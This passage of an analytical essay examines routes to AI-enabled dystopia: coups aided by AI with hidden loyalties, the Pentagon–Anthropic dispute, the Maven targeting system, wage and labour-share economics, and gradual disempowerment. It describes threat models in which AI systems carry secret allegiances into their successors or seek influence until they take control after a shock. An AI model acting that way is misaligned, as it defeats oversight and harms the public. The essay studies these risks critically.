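- **Secret loyalty.** Someone involved in building a system could give it a hidden allegiance. If it then helped to design its successors, it could pass the allegiance on, perhaps into systems that an army later adopts.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government could have the use of capabilities that nobody else can match. Rapid progress makes this likelier.

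To address these risks, they recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, that independent auditors look for hidden loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most powerful systems so that those institutions can check one another.

The first factor needs the fewest assumptions, since a leader can openly demand loyal AI systems and justify this as efficiency. The second depends on whether auditors can detect an allegiance that a system's maker has tried hard to conceal. The third depends on how fast AI improves, so anyone who doubts an intelligence explosion has less reason to worry about it.

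From the start, plotters would face the problem of controlling an AI more capable than they are. As a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out, they would have to trust it to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep it in check. This might deter a cautious leader, but it might not deter someone who expects a rival to try first.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the question of who may refuse a military order reached the American courts. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which both sides accept. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic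 gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal force, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. It objected to a supplier having any say in how Claude was used.

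On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon might declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. The judge, Rita Lin, remarked that using the act would imply the company was essential to national security, while the label would imply it was a danger to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

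Judge Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that once a model was deployed, the company could not see how the Pentagon used it, alter it or shut it down, and that the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority found the Pentagon's decision reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

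That worry is partly justified. At the hearing in May, Katsas said the model might not work in the ways the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. No commander wants to find out during a battle that a supplier objects to how its model is being used. But unpredictability is a reason to distrust every company's models, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

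The Pentagon's side also has a democratic argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI should not reserve control over lawful military uses. Anthropic replied that the appeals ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three pro-executive rulings since 2018.

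The dispute matters to the political case for dystopia because Anthropic's two limits existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. Like General Xu, Anthropic could refuse but could not stop someone else from taking its place. When it held out, Hegseth replied that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

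The dispute isn't evidence that the United States is becoming a dystopia. Anthropic is still in business, and one court has ruled for it. Officials were discussing work with its newer Mythos model within weeks of calling the company a threat. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 149 former judges, a group of retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Their filings show that plenty of people in the country can still oppose the government.

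### Maven and the school at Minab

Maven, a system built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite, drone and radar data with intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran, as Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. In March, the Pentagon gave it long-term status and funding.

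On 28 February, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

Accounts of who or what was at fault differ. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, and that an internal inquiry had blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) and the French report *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* retell these findings but give AI as the only cause in their headlines. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook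 India reported in September. David Petraeus, a retired general, told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so how far the software was to blame remains unknown.

These accounts may all be partly true. A person can approve a strike recommended by a system using old data, after the colleagues who might have caught the error have lost their jobs. Newsweek reported a pace of more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. Many teams work in parallel, so people had more than ninety seconds for each decision. But refusing an order takes time and information as well as courage, and a faster process with fewer analysts leaves people with less time and less information.

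Maven therefore supports a limited version of the argument. People launched the missiles, and there is no evidence that any of them wanted to refuse but could not. AI took over part of the checking, during which someone might have noticed that the target was a school.

### The critique of corporate power

Some critics think the focus on presidents and generals overlooks more important rulers, the technology companies. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that these companies take data on people's private lives as free raw material, use it to predict their behaviour, sell the predictions, and increasingly steer behaviour to make the predictions come true. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, sees today's AI as a product of that business, because only companies that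 had spent years gathering data and building data centres could develop it on this scale. Nearly everyone else now has to rent it from them.

Critics who share this view call talk of human extinction a distraction. They think it directs laws and research money towards a hypothetical machine, makes AI companies' products sound almost godlike, and lets these companies present themselves as humanity's guardians while they watch their customers and gain more power.

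The first part of the critique, about dependence, fits the evidence well. The Pentagon needed Claude enough to threaten to commandeer it. The second part is weaker, because a warning that AI could kill everyone can serve a company's interests and still be true. The two concerns also don't always compete. Anthropic, which warns of catastrophe more than most of its rivals, also risked billions of dollars in business over surveillance. The critics could fairly answer that the public's privacy should not depend on an executive's conscience.

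Whittaker has seen employees supply some of that conscience. In 2018 she and thousands of others at Google opposed the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the present system. Google let the contract lapse, and Palantir took up the work. The protest changed Google but only delayed the project. Employees will have less leverage if AI does more of the engineering.

### Who could still refuse

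One objection to the political case is that AI also helps citizens. Journalists can search leaked files faster, defendants can afford better legal advice, and protesters can organise. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies in which social media helped protest movements and populist parties. But citizens and governments don't gain equally. A police force can combine AI with its powers to demand data and make arrests, whereas a newspaper that exposes a crime needs a prosecutor, a court or an electorate to act on it.

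Exposure also depends on people inside the system. The public knows about the Minab inquiry because officials involved in it talked to Bloomberg. If machines had done the whole job, there might have been better records but nobody to leak them.

Others hope that rival elites will prevent this. No single person controls the AI companies, the army, the courts and Congress, and each has reasons to stop another from taking over. This makes a lone dictator less likely, though how much it helps depends on what the rivals compete for. When companies compete for a customer, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, one can accept work that another refuses. But a judge's ruling against a minister can hold, because the minister cannot simply choose a different judge. Rivals can also make a deal that leaves everyone else with no say, which would still be a dystopia for most people.

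The most promising answer is to build refusal into AI models. This is technically possible, at least in simple cases. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup could be a better safeguard than soldiers, since it would not tire or take bribes.

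Relying on AI models to refuse orders would also concentrate the risk. Any one of a thousand soldiers might refuse, but a thousand copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, and whoever can retrain or replace that model can remove every refusal at once. Built-in refusal is therefore a dependable check only if the law requires it of every supplier and outsiders can verify it. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court's majority treated a supplier's limits as a possible danger to military operations. If that view prevails, governments will have a legal reason to buy the models that refuse least.

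## The view that AI will end most people's economic bargaining power

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and other workers have a milder form of the same power because they can strike, quit or move to a competitor. Employers therefore have to pay for their labour, and governments that depend on their taxes have a reason to keep them healthy and educated. The economic case for dystopia is that AI could end this bargaining power for most people just by doing most work more cheaply than they can, even without a coup or an intelligence explosion.

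### How a machine caps a wage

Suppose a translator translates ten pages an hour, and software can translate them equally well for $6. An employer with the software has no reason to pay the translator more than $6 an hour. If the cost of running the software halves, that limit falls to $3. The translator can avoid the limit by moving to work that software does badly or expensively, so the overall effect on wages depends on how much of that work there is.

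In the past there was plenty of work left for people, partly because technology also creates new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, modelled both effects. Automation displaces people from old tasks, and new tasks in which people do better than machines "reinstate" them. In the model, new tasks always raise the labour share, the part of national income paid for work. When they applied the model to American industries, they found that displacement had sped up over the previous three decades, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement had weakened. This shift against workers began before today's AI.

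New tasks restore demand for labor, an effect called reinstatement, because people start with an advantage in them. If AI could learn each new task as quickly and cheaply as a person, the cost of using AI would cap wages for that work from the start.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out where this leads if AI can replicate all human work, given enough computing, and the supply of computing keeps growing. In the simplest version of the model, total output is

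Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the stock of computing, H is the amount of computing it would take to replicate everything people do, and A is the output from each unit of computing. The labour share is H/(Q + H). If Q equals H, workers receive half of all income. If Q then grows to 99 times H, output rises fiftyfold, workers are paid the same total as before, and their share falls to 1%. A general strike would then cost the economy 1% of its output. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, whereas in that future "we would not be missed".

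Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Even if AI is better at everything, computing is scarce, so it pays to leave people the work in which AI's lead is smallest. Restrepo agrees that people could still find work. Some jobs, such as those in hospitality or live performance, might never be automated because the economy can grow without more of that work. But their wages could not exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace the workers, or someone would automate the jobs.

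In Restrepo's model, total wages end up no lower than before AI, because otherwise a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing as they used to. The proof assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. People in a real AI-free zone would also need land and energy, and might have to outbid data centres for them. The proof also covers only total wages, so some workers can still lose. When algorithms improve suddenly, people whose last protected task is taken over by AI take an abrupt pay cut, even if other workers gain.

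People may keep their bargaining power longest in physical work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model so that seeing, moving and handling objects take far more computing than logic or mathematics. In this version, if essential physical tasks stay too expensive to automate, people keep a positive share of income even as the economy grows. A plumber might then keep some bargaining power long after an accountant had lost it, though former accountants could retrain as plumbers and push down plumbers' pay.

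### A richer country with poorer workers

In a country with an output of 100 and a labour share of 60%, workers earn 60 and the owners of capital earn 40. If AI doubles output to 200 and cuts the labour share to 25%, workers earn 50, a sixth less than before, and owners earn 150. Workers would break even at a share of 30%, the old share divided by the factor by which output grew. If output quadrupled, 15% would be enough.

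Wages can therefore rise while the labour share falls. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives the exact conditions in a standard type of growth model. They depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace labour with AI. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of AI leads firms to use 2% more AI relative to labour. More AI lowers the labour share whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only when σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings. If α is one third, more AI raises wages but lowers the labour share when σ is between 1 and 3, and lowers both when σ is above 3.

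Bargaining power can still decline in that middle range. Workers whose pay is rising may not notice that the economy depends on them less each year until they want something that employers or the government would rather not give.

### The Intelligence Curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) extend the argument from wages to politics in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays. They think states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten those in power by voting or rebelling. A state funded by taxes on wages builds schools, roads and courts because it collects more when its citizens become more productive. These investments benefit a state funded by oil much less. Many oil states have poorer citizens than their wealth would suggest, a pattern known as the resource curse.

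Drago and Laine expect AI to resemble oil. AI takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and governments will control it, and whoever collects the income will not need a skilled population. They think the resource curse would be stronger with AI, because oil runs out and oil states still need people to run the army and the ministries.

Citizens of different oil states have fared very differently, though. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who found that fear of revolt had led most Gulf monarchies, and Oman in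 particular, to build welfare states. Norway, which was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, did better still, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen.

In all three countries, what rulers did with the money depended on who could put pressure on them. Drago and Laine accept this, but expect AI surveillance and autonomous drones to make revolt hopeless. Their pessimism about autocracies therefore depends on machines replacing police and soldiers, which today's robots cannot do. Researchers also disagree about the resource curse itself. Most published studies find that oil harms political institutions, but some careful ones find no effect, an effect only in certain places or periods, or a benefit.

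The analogy with the resource curse is weakest for established democracies, whose citizens will already have the vote when the AI income arrives, as Norwegians did when they found oil. It may be too optimistic for countries without an AI industry, because they could lose wages to foreign AI and have no AI companies to tax, whereas oil states at least have oil revenue.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI raised corporate taxes to a similar share of revenue, governments would depend much less on their citizens' work.

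### Would wealth concentrate without limit?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider how much richer the owners of capital could become than everyone else. They start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Extra hammers are of little use without enough hands to hold them, so as people accumulated capital, each unit of it earned less and workers were paid more. If robots could hold the hammers, accumulating capital would no longer lower returns and raise wages in this way.

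Ownership would then determine income, and ownership is very unequal. A quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% own no shares. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich also earn higher returns, the gap keeps growing. If two fortunes start equal and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 8%, the first will be about six times as large after a century.

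In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but sees little reason to expect 100%. That would require AI to be a perfect substitute for people in every task, or the return on capital to stay above what investors require no matter how much they had already invested. Albrecht estimates that investors require 3–5% a year after depreciation. Rapid progress makes that return harder to earn because new machines make last year's obsolete. A chip that loses 30% of its value in a year has to earn roughly 34% to be worth buying.

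A dystopia does not require a labour share of zero, which Albrecht rightly calls a special case. If capital's share were 70%, workers would get 30%, and in the example where output doubles they would exactly break even. With any less growth, they would be poorer. For simplicity, Albrecht also measures inequality by the division between capital and labour, which leaves out who owns the capital. If everyone owned an equal part of it, a labour share of zero would not harm anyone's income.

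Trammell and Patel's prediction that wealth will concentrate without limit also depends on demanding conditions. Rich families would have to keep saving for generations, with no spendthrift heir and no war, revolution or heavy tax to interrupt them. Trammell and Patel suggest that AI might help by making societies more stable and by letting people control how their descendants use an inheritance. That could happen, but it concerns the distant future, and most people could lose their bargaining power long before then.

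### What economists forecast

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people to put numbers on these possibilities for the United States. Between October 2025 and February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and research organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents made forecasts for 2030 and 2050, both overall and on the assumption that AI had reached one of three levels by 2030:

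- **Slow progress.** AI can write a literature review as well as a capable PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress.** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid progress.** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

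On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows the median forecasts for 2050.

| | Recent figure | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
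| Unemployment | about 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

These are large changes, but not a collapse. In the rapid scenario, economists expect AI to reduce the labour force by about ten million people. Output would grow to about 2.3 times its 2025 level, so labour's share of it could fall to 24% before total pay dropped below its 2025 level. The economists forecast a share of 45%, which would raise total pay by more than 80%.

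Much less of this growth reaches the median household. Its income is forecast to rise by 24% in 27 years, while the economy more than doubles in 25. Population growth explains part of the difference, and the medians may not be fully consistent because respondents answered each question separately. Taken at face value, however, the forecast is that most people will be somewhat richer but have a smaller share of the economy. Living standards would not be dystopian, but people who had left the labour force could still have lost a secure livelihood.

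The median forecasts also leave out a great deal of uncertainty. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study, the economists' 80% range for 2050 in the rapid scenario is 1% to 7% for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Many of those who expected modest effects pointed out that earlier technologies took decades to spread into everyday use.

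There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the survey. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, although reweighting the economists to correct for who replied made little difference. It also closed nine months before *AI 2027*'s forecasters sharply shortened their timelines. AI that beats people at most tasks in 2030 is hard to reconcile with 55% of adults still being in the labour force twenty years later, unless adoption is very slow or people keep working for much lower pay. The economists may be right about adoption, but they may also have found the scenario hard to take literally.

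### Missing jobs and young workers

Employment data give some support to the economic case, but AI's role remains uncertain. By May 2026, most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, though they had begun to worry that it might, according to a press report quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young workers. In a 2025 study of American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that after generative AI spread, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it fell by 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers were much less affected. One would expect this pattern if AI does the routine tasks that companies used to give beginners.

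Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but as Karger and colleagues point out, the decline was not linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners directly, the losses should be largest at the companies that use it. But an employer might hire fewer people because it expects to use AI later, so the Danish result weakens the AI explanation without ruling it out. Two other studies point to limited effects. Gimbel and colleagues found that the mix of occupations in the United States had stayed broadly the same, and Davis found that wages in sectors highly exposed to AI had not fallen, even though employment there had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022.

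Even if AI caps pay, average wages can stay steady when companies keep their experienced staff and stop hiring lower-paid beginners. The people losing bargaining power would then be those who were never hired, and they do not appear in the wage data.

A newer report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US fits that pattern. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios (*1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs and names AI as a possible cause.

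More than half of the 1.5 million are jobs that the old trend predicted but employers never created, so the figure depends on whether that trend would have continued. Other plausible causes are the sharp rise in American interest rates that began in March 2022 and overhiring by many technology companies during the pandemic. The timing also counts against AI as the original cause, since the decline began only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when AI could do few office jobs from start to finish. AI agents are now far more capable, so AI could still be the reason hiring has stayed low.

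The missing jobs amount to roughly 1% of American employment. That loss is too small to end most workers' bargaining power, but it is serious for graduates looking for a first job. The case that AI is the cause would be much stronger if hiring fell most at the companies that use AI most, and if it stayed low when borrowing became cheaper.

### Could taxes share the gains?

A country twice as rich can afford to compensate its workers. In the earlier example, a 7% levy on the owners' income of 150 would replace the 10 that workers lost, and a 47% levy would restore labour's old 60% share of the total. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and distributing the returns. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, because a government would no longer have to let people keep most of their earnings to get them to work.

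The harder problem is whether people without economic leverage could get such a levy passed and keep it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread when industrialisation gave economic power to many workers who could easily organise. If they are right, democracy may weaken if workers lose that power. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an outcome in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as unlikely, though very bad. Trammell and Patel reply to the pessimists that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, which AI may spread more widely. They don't describe how this ability could give people a peaceful say in government, and any state would try hard to stop its citizens from acquiring it.

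Pensioners are better evidence for the optimists. They cannot strike, and few of them produce anything for sale, yet rich democracies pay them a large part of national income because they vote. People can therefore lose their economic leverage and still have some power, as long as elections decide who governs. But pensioners also have working children, and most workers expect to draw a pension themselves. If hardly anyone worked, recipients would need the consent of owners who had no such ties to them.

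Even a willing government would have to stop capital from leaving. Trammell and Patel point out that capital could move faster in an automated economy, because a robot factory doesn't need a skilled population nearby. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax on capital, and the investor puts all the returns into the other. The second country will hold twice as much as the first after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or in less than a year if it earns 100%. They conclude that a tax strong enough to contain inequality would need international agreement. Albrecht objects that as long as labour still matters, a tax on capital also hurts workers, because less investment means lower wages.

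People therefore have the best chance of securing a claim on AI's income while employers still need them. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 57% of the public but only 14% of economists supported a guaranteed job for anyone who wants one, while 48% of the public and 37% of economists supported a universal basic income. A later government could cancel either programme in a single budget. It would find it harder to confiscate shares that citizens already owned, at least where courts protect property, which is a good argument for giving people part of the capital as well as an allowance.

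## The view that people will lose influence gradually, without a takeover

Employers and rulers listen to people partly because they cannot manage without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because none of them could run without people. If AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute in almost every role, people could lose control of all three without a coup, a machine rebellion or a sudden leap in AI. Companies, officials and consumers would only have to keep choosing whatever works best for them at the time.

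### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. They see two reasons why many institutions do this. People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also without trying, because institutions depend on human work and judgement. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

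People supply most of the economy's work and demand. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and by one long-running measure about 60% of output goes to labour. Shops stock coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work, less of that money would come from wages, and companies would produce more for whoever had the money instead, including the firms that build and run AI.

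Managers would have good reasons to hand over decisions as well as tasks. A company that waits for a person to approve each investment will be slower than a competitor that doesn't. Employers pay social security contributions for people but not for software. Once people expect AI to take over a skill, fewer of them will spend years learning it, which leaves employers with fewer alternatives to AI.

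Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas, habits and stories compete to spread, and until now they could spread only through people. A good recipe catches on because it feeds those who use it, and a cult that ruins its members eventually dies out. This dependence on people has limited the harm that ideas can do, though it has not prevented ideologies that led to genocide. AI can now write and recommend material, and it may also become a large part of the audience. An idea could then spread without benefiting the people who believe it. AI could also test thousands of versions of a message, so propaganda might improve faster than people learn to resist it.

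Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make other companies' models behave like Sydney. The case shows that machines can help preserve a cultural pattern, but it is weak evidence that culture could continue without people, because it was people who shared the conversations, out of fascination with Sydney.

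States need people to pay taxes, enforce the law and staff government offices. Kulveit and colleagues point to soldiers, who might refuse an order, and to judges and officials, who use discretion when a rule would produce an absurd result. If AI drafts laws, interprets them and decides cases, the law may become too complex for anyone to use without AI. Elections could continue, but neither voters nor ministers would understand the government's work well enough to change it.

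The loss could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while controlling a shrinking share of what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with Indigenous peoples in North America, some of whom use modern tools to make and share more art than ever, although their cultures have little influence on the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

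### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between the three systems can do damage as well as protect them. States regulate markets and public opinion influences states, but the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both lawmakers and public attitudes. Asking one institution to make up for another also makes people more dependent on the one that helps, and the incentive to replace people affects all three systems at once.

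In the imaginary country of Arvenia, the government collects 200 billion a year, 150 billion from taxes on people's earnings and spending and 50 billion from companies. Banks and insurers begin using AI to assess loans and claims because those that don't are losing customers, and other industries follow. Twenty years later the government collects 400 billion, of which people pay only 80 billion, three AI companies of equal size pay 240 billion, and other businesses pay the rest.

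The government uses the new revenue to give every adult an allowance. Most people are better off than their parents were, and few complain. But they now depend on the state, and the state depends on three companies. If one of them moved abroad, the government would lose as much revenue as the whole population pays in tax.

By this time most Arvenians get their news, their advice and much of their companionship from AI assistants made by the same three companies. The companies tune the assistants to keep people coming back, and people grow fond of them. A campaign to restrict the assistants fails because many voters resent an attack on something they rely on.

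Then a party proposes that a human official should decide every court case and benefit claim. The ministry's AI adviser reports, correctly, that waiting times would triple and that one of the three companies would probably leave for a neighbouring country with looser rules. Parliament drops the plan. Ten years later, hardly any officials remember how to do the work, so the plan would be impractical even if Parliament wanted it.

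The companies keep buying land and electricity for data centres, so rents and power bills rise faster than the allowance. Voters elect a party that promises to increase it. The new ministers ask the AI that manages the budget how much they can afford, and it truthfully answers that a large increase would drive a company away and leave less money to distribute. They raise the allowance slightly, but by less than rents rise.

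Every AI system in Arvenia did what its users asked, and nobody broke the law. Kulveit and colleagues' central claim is that a society can drift away from what people want even while each machine follows its instructions. But the story relies heavily on companies being able to move to the neighbouring country. If the two governments agreed on common taxes and rules, companies couldn't escape them by moving there, and the AI advisers' truthful answers would be different. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI need international coordination, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because countries and companies that give up more of AI's benefits have more reason to get round them.

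### Christiano's whimper and bang

Much of this argument goes back to Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* (2019), which starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. A campaign can discover by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so it helps most with the measurable goals. Police forces might reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers.

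For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually choosing measures would become too complicated for them, and they would leave it to AI systems that were themselves pursuing something measurable. Meanwhile, people would be getting richer, so they might never agree that anything had gone wrong. Christiano called this going out with a "whimper".

The essay's other ending, a "bang", involves AI systems that try to expand their influence. Training might favour them, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. They would remain helpful until society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, cyberattack or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures that left the influence-seeking systems in control.

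Christiano described what might happen if developers failed to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if developers succeeded. Their claim is harder to defend than his, because AI that reliably obeyed people would also obey an instruction to hand control back.

Carl Shulman raised a related problem in a comment on the essay. He argued that AI systems with bad goals would end up controlling military force that humanity could not overcome, though some readers had pictured a future without robot armies. If AI is obedient, people would face no such army, and only competition, disagreement among themselves, or dependence on systems they no longer know how to run could hold them back. Those obstacles can be severe, but people have sometimes overcome each of them, so the case for permanent disempowerment is weaker if AI is obedient.

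### Damage that builds up until a shock

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another slow route to disaster, "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms weaken society over many years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Most writing about existential risk from AI instead concerns "decisive" events, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, fabricated recordings have made it hard to know what to believe, and criminals can get into other networks through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments cannot organise a joint response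 because each is struggling with crises and failing infrastructure at home, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

| | Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Accumulative risk (Kasirzadeh) |
|---|---|---|
| What builds up | Institutions' ability to run without people | Damage that makes society fragile |
| What AI must be able to do | Replace people in almost every important role | Cause serious harm in several areas |
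| What people may notice first | Growth, convenience and better services | Unemployment, fraud, cyberattacks and distrust |
| How it ends | Possibly in a rich and orderly society that people no longer control | In a collapse after a shock |

If the shock never came, the society that Kasirzadeh describes would be badly damaged but might still recover, whereas people in Arvenia would go on losing influence. A society could also collapse from accumulated damage while people still held every important job. The two dangers call for different defences. Backup power stations and early warnings of trouble would help against a collapse, but they would not make a minister's decisions effective.

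Christiano's bang has features of both. It needs a shock, as accumulative risk does, but it leaves behind powerful AI systems that people cannot get rid of.

One objection to accumulative risk is that humanity recovered after earlier civilisations collapsed. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent. After Covid-19, world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. To show that recovery would be impossible, someone would have to identify something that survivors could not rebuild.

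### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

The most direct data so far are about individuals, not institutions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

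They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly looked for conversations with the potential to cause one of three problems:

- **Reality distortion.** Claude might confirm a user's delusion about a government plot.
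- **Value judgement distortion.** A user might let Claude decide who is a good person or whether a partner deserves forgiveness.
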